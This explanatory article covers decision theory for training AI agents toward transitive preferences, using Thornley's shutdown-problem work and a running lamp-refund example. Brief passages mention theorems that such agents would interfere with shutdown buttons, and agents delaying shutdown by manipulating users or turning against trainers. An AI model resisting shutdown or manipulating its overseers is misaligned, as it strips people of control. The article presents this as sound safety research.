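# Training artificial agents to have transitive preferences

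## Preferences, choices and trained agents

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, an agent's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it also chooses X over Z. Transitivity is one of the few axioms from which twentieth-century economists and philosophers derived expected utility theory. They were mostly thinking of people, or idealized people. The proposal to train artificial agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions) to have transitive preferences is much more recent.

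Suppose a language model agent with access to an online shop's order system handles customer complaints. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats this kind of deployment as one of the main current uses of AI agents. Three customers each report that a lamp arrived broken. For the first, the agent can either refund the money or send a new lamp, and it refunds. For the second, it can either send a new lamp or offer store credit, and it sends the lamp. For the third, it can either refund the money or offer store credit. If the agent's choices are transitive, it refunds. If it offers store credit, its choices form a cycle, because it has chosen a refund over a new lamp, a new lamp over store credit, and store credit over a refund.

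Circular preferences are awkward for the shop because no remedy ranks highest for the agent, since each one loses to another. When all three are on offer, whichever one the agent picks, it passes up a remedy that it would have chosen if offered only those two.

### Lotteries and expected utility

An agent rarely knows exactly what its action will lead to. For example, a lamp it orders may get lost in the post. Decision theorists therefore describe an action as a *lottery*, which is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities sum to 1. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) stresses that these probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs, which may be inaccurate.

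A *utility* is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a lamp that arrives has utility 10, a lamp that goes missing 0, a refund 8 and store credit 5. If the agent thinks the lamp has a 0.7 chance of arriving, then sending it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An agent that maximizes expected utility will give a refund if it can (8), send the lamp if it can't give a refund (7), and give store credit (5) only if it can do neither. With a better courier and a 0.9 chance of arrival, sending the lamp has an expected utility of 9, so the agent will choose it over the refund.

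The choices are transitive with either courier because the ordering of numbers is transitive: if 8 is more than 7 and 7 is more than 5, then 8 is more than 5. But an agent can be transitive without maximizing the expectation of anything. Several further conditions must hold before transitivity implies that it does.

Utility also differs from money, even when the outcomes are sums of money. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives the standard example that most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss for two million or nothing, although the average payout is the same. It also describes a risk-averse agent who takes $300,000 over an even chance of a million, but would take the gamble over $275,000. Neither choice is irrational in the theory's sense. The first few hundred thousand dollars add more utility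 for this agent than the next few hundred thousand.

### Where an agent's choices come from

A modern AI agent acquires its dispositions to choose through training, rather than by having engineers write numbers like 10, 8 and 5 into it.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment one timestep at a time. The environment's current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives *rewards*, which are numbers that the designers' program computes from what happened. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total reward.

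Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which every pair of state and action yields a reward and the agent always knows which state it is in. Every such process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. Training can therefore remove the randomness from an agent's choices without reducing its reward, and an agent that reaches the optimum may well take the same action every time it is in a given state. Randomness tends to persist where removing it would not increase reward. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of a coffee-fetching agent choosing between two identical cups. Many reinforcement learning agents start out choosing at random. Because the user is happy with either cup, training doesn't push the agent toward one of them, and it continues to choose at random.

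The reward is part of the training process, not the agent's utility function. After training, the policy runs without the reward, and the agent's behaviour shows only the policy's preferences, whether or not they match what the designers rewarded. Thornley models the agent as it behaves after training, so the formal framework in *The shutdown problem* has states, actions and lotteries but no reward function.

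Language models are trained in more stages. Developers first train a neural network to predict text one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a narrower set of examples, or with rewards for good answers, which changes the network's parameters and therefore its answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

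At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this *sampling*, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A setting called the *temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the shop's agent has finished deliberating and the next token will be either "refund", with probability 0.7, or "replace", with probability 0.3. The agent refunds 70% of the time at temperature 1, about 84% at temperature 0.5, and about 60% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the more likely token, so the agent always refunds.

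In practice, a model served over the internet can give varying answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, affects the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours, which presumably matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. Users also cannot always lower the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request that sets a temperature other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many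 companies' models.

### Preference as behavior

Thornley defines a trained agent's preferences only in terms of its choices. An agent prefers X to Y, such as a refund to a replacement, if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y in choices between the two. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically, with some positive probability of choosing each.

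This definition sets a high bar for a preference. An agent that refunds 99 times in 100 lacks a preference between refunding and replacing, just like one that flips a coin. The definition also makes preferences depend on settings unrelated to what the network has learned. The shop's agent, with its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, lacks a preference at temperature 1 but has one at temperature 0, even though its parameters are the same. On this definition, then, preferences belong to the whole system as deployed. Because sampling at any temperature above 0 normally leaves every token some chance, anyone who measures a language model's preferences has to pick a threshold, such as 0.95, and count choices made with at least that probability as deterministic.

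Other writers define preference differently. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* says that an agent weakly prefers one outcome to another when the first is at least as desirable. The book defends the assumption that agents have preferences between all pairs of outcomes by arguing that an agent must act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to the other. This argument fails on Thornley's definition. The coffee-fetching agent takes the left cup but has no preference for it, because it may take the right one tomorrow. Some economists use a different behavioral test, on which an agent lacks a preference when it sticks with whatever it already has. Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo.

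Thornley defines preference by behavior because a designer who wants agents that allow humans to shut them down cares about what those agents do, and "preference" is convenient shorthand for that. Another reason is the limited evidence for preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* discusses human preferences over acts, which a machine is supposed to serve, but acknowledges that one can realistically expect to observe only people's choices. This seems at least as true of a neural network, whose parameters can be inspected but are hard to interpret.

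Thornley openly accepts that this definition leaves out part of what "preference" ordinarily means. The ordinary word also involves liking, wanting and judging better, and he does not claim that these reduce to behavior. A commuter who takes the same seat every morning out of habit prefers that seat in the technical sense, but may not care about it. In Thornley's earlier paper, weak preference was a primitive notion, and a separate assumption connected it with behavior: an agent will deterministically not choose an action when it prefers another available one. Readers who balk at machines "wanting" things could substitute "acts like it wants", as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent. The later definition makes the assumption unnecessary for choices between two options, but under it, the claim that an agent has a preference implies nothing about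 the agent's welfare or inner workings.

### Constructive decision theory

Decision theory traditionally has a descriptive branch, about how people choose, and a normative branch, about how rational agents would choose. Thornley proposes a third, *constructive decision theory*, about how we want artificial agents to choose and how to create agents that choose that way. In this project, philosophers and decision theorists look for a few simple, formal conditions on an agent's preferences and prove that any agent that meets them will behave in some desirable way. Machine learning engineers help design a training regimen that gets agents to meet the conditions.

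The hope comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and others, who showed that a few modest-looking conditions can together imply the maximization of expected utility. If an agent satisfies the conditions, nobody has to train it separately to maximize expected utility. Transitivity alone has a smaller effect of the same kind. If a transitive agent reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over D, it will also choose A over D, even if its designers never showed it that pair.

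Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to an earlier plan when one's present preferences favor dropping it. Thornley thinks this hardly matters for building agents. An agent can stick to a plan whether or not doing so is rational, and designers can try to train this behavior if it is useful. Transitivity is likewise a design choice in this setting, and designers don't need to defend it as a law of reason.

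Thornley's 2024 theorems show that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions interfere with their shutdown buttons. Transitivity is one of those conditions, as David Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley's remedy keeps transitivity and gives up a different condition. Thorstad also argues that the proposed remedies greatly reduce performance, but he leaves open whether that loss is worth accepting.

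Everything then depends on whether training can produce the conditions, and Thornley is optimistic about transitivity. He states a version of it for deterministic choices, which he calls Behavioral Transitivity, and writes that we can "very plausibly" instil conditions as simple as this one. He contrasts this with two more ambitious goals, which are to train agents that always do what we want and to train agents with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. In pursuing either goal, designers might reward the wrong things, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards without designers being able to check, or the agent might begin to work against its trainers partway through. Thornley attributes much of each difficulty to complexity, since both goals depend on human preferences, which no simple formula captures. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it delays it by manipulating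 the user, but not if it does such good work that the user keeps it running. To tell these cases apart, a training process has to track what people want.

To check the shop's agent for Behavioral Transitivity, an auditor needs a record of which remedy the agent picks from each pair, but does not need to know which remedy is best. This makes checking easier, but it also means that an agent can pass while choosing badly. An agent that always favors store credit over a new lamp and a new lamp over a refund can be just as transitive as one with the order reversed, even if its choices infuriate customers. Thornley's evidence that transitivity is easier to instil is earlier research suggesting that this is true of simpler conditions in general, not an experiment on transitivity itself. Although the condition takes one line to write down, it covers every triple of options the agent could ever face,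 and it may not be simple for a neural network to learn.

What does transitivity require of an agent whose choices are partly random and whose options can be described in more than one way? Can training produce transitive preferences in language models as well as in small reinforcement learning agents, and do those preferences stay transitive for options that weren't in training? If training can produce them, how close does a transitive agent come to maximizing expected utility, and does transitivity help with practical features such as an off switch?

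## What transitivity requires of deterministic choices

As Thornley states it, Behavioral Transitivity requires that if an agent deterministically chooses X over Y and Y over Z, then it deterministically chooses X over Z. The letters can stand for any three options in any order. Three remedies for a broken lamp, for example, can be assigned to the letters in six ways, and the condition must hold for all six.

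Let "X beats Y" mean that the agent deterministically chooses X over Y when offered the two, and say that the agent *settles* a pair if one option beats the other. If it doesn't settle a pair, it chooses stochastically. The agent can therefore treat each pair in three ways. Three options form three pairs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations, few enough to check individually.

The shop's agent can choose one option from each of the three pairs in eight ways. Six of these produce a ranking, such as refund over lamp, lamp over credit, and refund over credit. The other two are cycles, one in each direction.

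Now suppose the agent chooses deterministically on two pairs and leaves the third to chance, which it can do in twelve ways. One remedy, say the lamp, is in both deterministic pairs. If the agent always chooses the lamp over both other remedies, or always chooses both of them over the lamp, it satisfies Behavioral Transitivity. But if it always chooses a refund over the lamp and the lamp over credit, Behavioral Transitivity requires it to always choose a refund over credit, and even 99 times in 100 would not be enough. Six of the twelve patterns violate the requirement in this way.

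With only one settled pair, or none, no chain exists and no violation is possible.

| Pairs settled | Patterns | Satisfy the condition | Violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 rankings | 2 cycles |
| 2 | 12 | 6 (one option beats both others or loses to both) | 6 chains with a missing link |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 19 | 8 |

Thirteen of the 19 passing patterns fit a single utility ranking with ties, meaning that one can number the remedies so that the agent always takes the one with the higher number and randomizes between those with equal numbers. These are the six rankings without ties, the six patterns with a tie at the top or the bottom, and the pattern in which everything ties. The remaining six patterns have exactly one settled pair. For example, if the agent always takes a refund over the lamp but randomizes between credit and each of them, credit's number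 would have to equal both the refund's and the lamp's, which is impossible because the refund's number is higher than the lamp's.

### Agents that pass by having no preferences

Behavioral Transitivity constrains the choice between X and Z only when the agent deterministically chooses X over Y and Y over Z. If either of those choices is stochastic, the condition allows any behavior between X and Z, so an agent that tosses a coin every time satisfies it vacuously. Of the 19 patterns that satisfy the condition, only the six rankings contain such a chain of deterministic choices.

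A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the share of pairs that the agent settles. Suppose an agent has no order in its preferences. It settles each pair with some fixed probability, in a random direction, and tosses a coin on the rest. If it settles every pair, it violates the condition on a quarter of triples. If it settles 80% of pairs, the rate rises to 32%, because missing links are more common than cycles. If it settles only 10% of pairs, the rate is about 1.4%, which makes the agent look far more orderly than it is.

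A training process that only penalized violations of transitivity could likewise succeed by producing an agent that chooses at random. Training must therefore also instill some preferences. Thornley observed in his 2024 paper that an agent with no preferences, even between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, would always choose stochastically between those outcomes and so wouldn't be useful.

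Training need not instil very many preferences, though. If an agent satisfies Behavioral Transitivity, the nine preferences between neighbors in a ranking of ten options fix its choices on all 45 pairs.

### Cycles and missing links

*Acyclicity* is a weaker condition, which requires that no chain of preferences lead from an option back to itself. Among three options it excludes only the two cycles, so 25 of the 27 patterns satisfy it.

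Suppose the shop's agent chooses a refund over the lamp, the lamp over credit, and credit over a refund. Retraining it to toss a coin between credit and a refund makes its preferences acyclic. They still violate Behavioral Transitivity, because the agent chooses a refund over the lamp and the lamp over credit but doesn't always choose a refund over credit. To satisfy this stronger condition, the shop has to reverse one of the three original choices or turn two of them into coin tosses.

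Acyclicity is enough to avoid the problem that circular preferences caused for the shop. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove that if preferences are acyclic, every finite set of options contains at least one that no other member beats. Such an option can be found by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to an option that beats the current one. Without cycles, this search never returns to an earlier option, so in a finite set it must stop.

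Behavioral Transitivity implies acyclicity. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A beats D, so D cannot beat A. The same reasoning covers loops of any length. Behavioral Transitivity is also easier to audit than acyclicity, because an auditor needs to check only triples. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while the agent chooses at random between A and C and between B and D. No three of these options form a cycle, so an auditor looking for cycles has to check loops of every length. But the triple A, B and C violates Behavioral Transitivity, because A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C.

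Economists have long had a name for Behavioral Transitivity, or something very close to it. Amartya Sen called a relation *quasi-transitive* when its strict part ("prefers" rather than "likes at least as much") is transitive. Thornley's Behavioral Transitivity is quasi-transitivity with preference defined by choice.

### The sweetening test

Most of decision theory uses a stronger condition, transitivity of weak preference. An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y if it prefers X or is indifferent between the two. Applying this condition to a trained agent requires a way to tell when a stochastic choice expresses indifference.

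Thornley's test is to improve or worsen one option slightly and see whether the agent still chooses stochastically. A *sweetening* of X is any option that the agent prefers to X, and a *souring* of X is any option to which it prefers X. The agent is *indifferent* between X and Y if it lacks a preference between them and prefers all sweetenings of X to Y, all sweetenings of Y to X, X to all sourings of Y, and Y to all sourings of X. If it still lacks a preference after some sweetening or souring of X or Y, it has a *preferential gap* between them.

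Thornley illustrates indifference with two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. If a fourth bill is added to either envelope, you will take that one. His example of a gap is a choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. At some pair of salaries you would lack a preference, and raising one salary by a dollar wouldn't give you a preference. In the shop, the agent may choose randomly between a $40 refund and a new lamp. If it still chooses randomly when the refund is $41, and it always takes $41 over $40, it has a gap. The second condition is needed because a sweetening is something the agent itself prefers, whatever its designers think of it.

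The six patterns that fit no utility ranking all contain gaps. Suppose an agent prefers the refund to the lamp but has no preference between credit and either of them. Replacing the refund with the lamp then makes that option worse, but not enough for the agent to prefer credit. In the seven patterns that fit a ranking only with ties, testing a fourth option could still show that a tie is a gap.

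Behavioral Transitivity implies that every lack of preference is either indifference or a gap. Without it, there would be a third possibility, in which improving an option turns the agent against it. For example, the agent might toss a coin between a $40 refund and the lamp, always take $41 over $40, and yet always take the lamp over $41. Behavioral Transitivity rules this out, because an agent that always takes the lamp over $41 and $41 over $40 must also always take the lamp over $40, so it can't be tossing a coin between them.

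The more usual approach takes weak preference as basic. An agent is then indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a gap if it weakly prefers neither. Thornley avoids this approach because weak preference is hard to define in terms of choices. The two approaches agree if weak preference is transitive and there are enough options for each gap to be revealed by some sweetening or souring. They differ when options are scarce. For example, an agent that tosses a coin over everything has no sweetenings or sourings that could reveal a gap, so Thornley's definition makes it indifferent between all options.

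### Deriving transitivity of weak preference

Weak preference is transitive if an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Thornley, citing Sen, splits this into three conditions: a preference followed by a preference gives a preference (PP), a preference followed by an indifference gives a preference (PI), and two indifferences give an indifference (II). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also lists IP, in which an indifference followed by a preference gives a preference.

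In his argument about expected utility, Thornley assumes transitivity of weak preference as a condition that competent agents can be expected to satisfy. With indifference defined by the sweetening test, however, it follows from Behavioral Transitivity:

1. PP. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By Behavioral Transitivity, it prefers X to Z.
2. PI. The agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z. Since it prefers X to Y, X is a sweetening of Y. Indifference between Y and Z means that it prefers every sweetening of Y to Z, so it prefers X to Z.
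3. IP. The agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Y to Z. Now Z is a souring of Y, and indifference between X and Y means that the agent prefers X to every souring of Y. So it prefers X to Z.
4. II, first half. The agent is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z. Suppose it preferred X to Z. Then X would be a sweetening of Z, and because the agent is indifferent between Y and Z, it would prefer X to Y. But it lacks a preference between X and Y. Supposing that it preferred Z to X leads to the same contradiction, so it lacks a preference between X and Z.
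5. II, second half. Take any sweetening W of X. Since the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers W to Y. That makes W a sweetening of Y, so the agent also prefers W to Z. The same two steps work for sweetenings of Z and for sourings of either option. The lack of preference between X and Z therefore passes the whole test, and the agent is indifferent between them.

Two successive weak preferences can only take one of these forms, so the proof is complete. Only the first step uses Behavioral Transitivity. The other steps follow from the definition of indifference. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Thornley remarks that the instances of transitivity he needs there are built into his definitions.

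We now have to show that the agent is indifferent. One sweetening that leaves it choosing randomly is enough to establish a gap, but no finite number of tests can establish indifference, because indifference is a claim about all sweetenings and sourings. Behavioral Transitivity helps a little. If adding one cent to the refund makes the agent choose it over the lamp every time, and the agent always takes more money over less, then adding a dollar must do the same. Other kinds of improvement, such as faster payment, need their own tests.

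Thornley proposes to train indifference in two stages. His example is an agent that earns money for its user and chooses between two lotteries, each with an even chance of shutdown after one step or after two. The first lottery pays the user a dollar if shutdown comes after one step, and the second pays a dollar if it comes after two. The designers first train the agent to choose stochastically between the two. Then they raise the first lottery's payment to two dollars and train the agent to choose that lottery every time. They do the same for other sweetenings and sourings. His other conditions imply that changing only the chances of early and late shutdown is neither a sweetening nor a souring, so the training only has to cover changes in what happens given each shutdown time.

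Even so, the definition requires a stochastic choice to become certain when an offer improves, however small the improvement. A language model sampled at a temperature above 0 is unlikely to meet this requirement if its probabilities shift gradually as an offer gets better. If adding one cent to an offer raises the model's probability of choosing it from 50% to 51%, the model has a gap in Thornley's sense, even though the cent made that choice more likely.

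### Luce's cups of coffee

People also fail to notice small differences, which economists have long known is a problem for transitive indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, pointed out that standard theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they can't do. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's original example, in which a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the person will be indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first and the last.

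The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with 1,000 cups, numbered 0 to 999 by how many grains of sugar they contain. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar always picks the less sweet cup if the two differ by at least 100 grains, and picks at random otherwise. Do these choices violate transitivity?

The drinker's choices satisfy Behavioral Transitivity. If cup X beats cup Y, and cup Y beats cup Z, then X and Z differ by at least 200 grains, so the drinker always picks X. The choices also don't refute transitivity of weak preference on Thornley's definitions, because the drinker isn't indifferent between neighboring cups. For example, cup 301 beats cup 401 by exactly 100 grains, so it is a sweetening of cup 401. But it differs from cup 400 by only 99 grains, so the drinker chooses between those two at random. The lack of preference between cups 400 and 401 therefore survives a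 sweetening, which makes it a gap.

Luce would call the same choices intransitive indifference, while in Thornley's vocabulary they are transitive preferences with gaps. Either way, no single ranking with ties describes the drinker's choices. They can be described by giving each cup a number and setting a threshold, so that one cup beats another if its number is higher by more than the threshold. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved which preferences over finitely many options have this form, and Suzuki states the conditions. One of them is that if A beats B and B beats C, then any fourth option D must lose to A or beat C.

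That condition separates two kinds of gap that Thornley's definition groups together. The coffee drinker has gaps because nearby cups taste the same. The person choosing between accountancy and clowning may have a gap because the careers are good in such different ways, and that gap can be wide. Suppose this person always prefers a higher accountant's salary to a lower one, but wavers between accountancy and the circus whether the salary is $50,000, $60,000 or $70,000. These four options violate Scott and Suppes's condition, so no single scale with a fixed threshold can produce the choices. A designer who wants agents with wide gaps should therefore test them with large improvements as well as small ones.

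### Suzumura consistency

*Suzumura consistency*, which Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976, forbids any loop of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Bossert and Suzumura show that transitivity of weak preference implies Suzumura consistency, which in turn implies acyclicity. Neither Suzumura consistency nor quasi-transitivity implies the other. If neighboring cups count as equally good, the coffee drinker's preferences are quasi-transitive but violate Suzumura consistency, because the drinker weakly prefers cup 999 to cup 998, cup 998 to cup 997, and so on down to cup 0, but strictly prefers cup 0 to cup 999.

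This independence disappears on Thornley's definitions. Neighboring cups are no longer equally good, so there is no loop, and the derivation above shows that any agent that satisfies Behavioral Transitivity has transitive weak preferences and is therefore Suzumura consistent. But a Suzumura-consistent agent can violate Behavioral Transitivity. One example is an agent that always refunds rather than sending a lamp, always sends a lamp rather than giving credit, and tosses a coin between a refund and credit. The lamp is a souring of the refund, so an agent that was indifferent between a refund and credit would prefer credit to the lamp. This agent prefers the lamp, so its coin toss doesn't express indifference. It has no weak preference between credit and a refund, and so there is no loop.

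One reason to assume less than transitivity is that transitivity requires an agent to have additional preferences, whereas Suzumura consistency only rules some out. That makes transitivity an odder demand on an agent that is supposed to have gaps in its preferences. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which defends artificial agents with incomplete preferences against the charge that they can be exploited, mostly assumes only Suzumura consistency. Since transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, the results also hold for transitive agents. Suzumura first proposed the condition for collective choice, but Bossert's *Suzumura-consistent relations* (2018) also covers applications to individual decisions.

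The case for the weaker condition rests largely on a theorem of Suzumura's. A set of preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ordering, without dropping or reversing any of them, if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. So if the shop's agent has a missing link, its preferences are incomplete but not contradictory, and further training could add the preference for a refund over credit without changing the others. If the preferences form a cycle, the shop has to change at least one of them. When an agent has no gaps in its preferences, Suzumura consistency and transitivity of weak preference are equivalent, so the choice between the two conditions doesn't matter.

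### More than three options

With three options, an agent can easily satisfy Behavioral Transitivity by chance. There are eight ways to settle all three pairs, and six of them are transitive, so an agent that settled each pair by a single coin toss and stuck to the results would be transitive three times in four. The odds fall quickly as options are added, because each new option forms a pair with every existing one. Five options form ten pairs, which an agent can settle in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Only 120 of these are transitive, one for each order in which the five can be ranked.

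| Options | All pairs settled: transitive / total | Stochastic choices allowed: transitive / total | Of these transitive patterns, rankings with or without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 / 8 | 19 / 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 / 64 | 219 / 729 | 75 |
| 5 | 120 / 1,024 | 4,231 / 59,049 | 541 |

With ten options and a deterministic choice between every pair, about one pattern in ten million is transitive. Even when stochastic choices are allowed, an agent without any order in its preferences is unlikely to be transitive, since only 7% of all patterns with five options are transitive. Of these 4,231 transitive patterns, 3,690 contain gaps, so transitivity on its own does little to make an agent's preferences complete.

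These fractions measure how much transitivity rules out, not how hard it is to learn. An agent that gives each of ten options a score and always picks the higher-scoring one needs only ten numbers to make all 45 pairwise choices transitive. An agent that learned each comparison separately would have to make all 45 choices consistent with one another.

It also matters which pair an agent gets wrong. Suppose it ranks five options from A to E and always chooses the higher-ranked one, except that it chooses B over A. Its choices are still transitive, because they fit a ranking with B first and A second. If its only exception is instead to choose E over A, it violates the condition on three of the ten triples, those that contain A, E and one other option. It violates the condition on the same three triples even if it chooses E over A only one time in 100.

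## Transitivity when choices are partly random

A language model sampled at a temperature above 0 almost never chooses anything with probability exactly 1, so it vacuously satisfies the literal version of Behavioral Transitivity. The condition becomes informative only if choices above some probability threshold count as deterministic. In an earlier version of his proposal, Thornley defined preference as "reliable" choice but did not say how reliable the choice must be.

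With a *choice threshold* of 0.95, an agent prefers X to Y if it chooses X at least 95% of the time, and it lacks a preference if it chooses each more than 5% of the time. Behavioral Transitivity requires that if the agent chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least 95% of the time, it also chooses X over Z at least 95% of the time.

Raising the threshold can make this condition easier or harder to satisfy, because it makes preferences rarer as well as more reliable. Suppose the shop's agent chooses a refund over a lamp 96% of the time, a lamp over credit 96% of the time, and a refund over credit 93% of the time. At a threshold of 0.90, it has all three preferences and passes. At 0.95, it loses only the preference for a refund over credit, so it fails. At 0.97, it has none of the three preferences, so it passes again. Anyone who reports that a model is transitive should therefore give the threshold,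 and preferably results at several thresholds.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Psychologists and economists use a family of conditions that need no threshold. Write P(X, Y) for the probability that an agent chooses X when offered X and Y, and suppose that P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) are both at least 1/2. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives three conditions on the remaining pair:

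- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: P(X, Z) is at least 1/2.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: P(X, Z) is at least the smaller of P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: P(X, Z) is at least the larger of the two.

The weak condition is of little use to a designer, because an agent that chooses X over Y and Y over Z 95% of the time each satisfies it even if it chooses X over Z only half the time. The moderate condition is equivalent to satisfying Behavioral Transitivity at every threshold of 1/2 or higher. If P(X, Z) were lower than both of the other two rates, an auditor could set the threshold at the smaller of those rates and find a violation. The strong condition implies the moderate one, so it also guarantees Behavioral Transitivity at all of these thresholds.

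### One score for each option

An agent whose options all lie on a single scale will satisfy the strong condition, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains. If the probability of a choice depends only on how far apart the two options are, and Y lies between X and Z, then X and Z are at least as far apart as either is from Y, so the choice between them must be at least as lopsided as either choice involving Y.

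The *Bradley–Terry model* is a standard version of this idea. It gives each option a score s, and the probability of choosing X over Y is

P(X, Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y))).

If X and Y have equal scores, the probability of choosing X is 1/2. If X's score is higher by about 2.94, the probability is 0.95. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability of choosing X divided by the probability of choosing Y. In this model, the odds are e raised to the power of X's score minus Y's. Score differences add along a chain of options, so the odds multiply.

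Now suppose that the agent chooses X over Y with probability 0.95, and Y over Z with the same probability. Each of these choices has odds of 19 to 1, so the odds of choosing X over Z are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a probability of 361/362, or about 0.997. The agent is more reliable when choosing between X and Z than between X and Y or Y and Z, so it passes comfortably at a threshold of 0.95.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that an agent that fits the model is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction. In this example, each direction has a probability of about 0.25%, so an auditor who asks each of the three questions once will see a cycle about one time in 200.

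Language models nearly have this structure. The network computes a score for every possible next token, and at temperature 1 the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference in their scores. If the score for "refund" stayed the same whatever the alternative was, the shop's agent would be a Bradley–Terry agent. But the network computes its scores from the whole prompt, including both offers, so the score for "refund" can change when the alternative changes from a lamp to credit. The network's design therefore guarantees neither strong nor weak stochastic transitivity.

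### A new ranking for every choice

Randomness can also enter before the comparison. A model that reasons before it answers might think mainly about cost on one occasion and mainly about speed on another. Suppose that for each choice the agent draws a complete ranking of its options at random, then picks whichever of the two options offered ranks higher. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) calls this a mixture model. The agent's preferences are transitive at every moment, but its ranking can change from one choice to the next.

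For such an agent, the chain from X to Z comes with a weaker guarantee:

P(X, Z) ≥ P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) − 1.

In the proof, the agent draws a ranking, which fails to put X above Y with probability 1 − P(X, Y) and fails to put Y above Z with probability 1 − P(Y, Z). The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of these probabilities. If neither failure occurs, the ranking puts X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z.

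If both rates are 0.95, each failure has a probability of 0.05, so the bound guarantees only 0.90 for X over Z, which is below the threshold. An agent can reach this bound. If it draws the ranking X, Y, Z 90% of the time, Y, Z, X 5% of the time and Z, X, Y 5% of the time, it chooses X over Y at 0.95, Y over Z at 0.95 and X over Z at 0.90. To guarantee 0.95 for X over Z, a designer would need 0.975 for each of the other two pairs. The guarantee is weaker for longer chains. In a ranking of ten options, rates of 0.95 between all neighbors guarantee only 0.55 between the first and last.

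If the first two choices each have probability 1, so does the third, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Behavioral Transitivity as Thornley states it therefore holds for every agent of this kind. Violations are possible only when the threshold for a preference is below 1.

Rankings can even combine into a cycle. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student repeatedly offers his adviser two of three meeting places, and she picks the one closer to where she has just taught. From nearest to farthest, the places are alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, though she follows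 a single ranking each day.

If choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three rates in a cycle of three options cannot all exceed 2/3. A ranking with X above Y and Y above Z cannot have Z above X, so any ranking is consistent with at most two of the three steps in the cycle, and the three rates add up to at most 2. For a cycle of n options the limit is (n − 1)/n, so a mixture of rankings can produce a cycle with every rate at 0.95 only if the cycle has at least 20 options.

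The table compares four agents. "Vacuously" means that the agent has no chain of preferences at that threshold.

| X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Weak | Strong | Possible mixture of rankings | Behavioral Transitivity at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes | no | no | vacuously |
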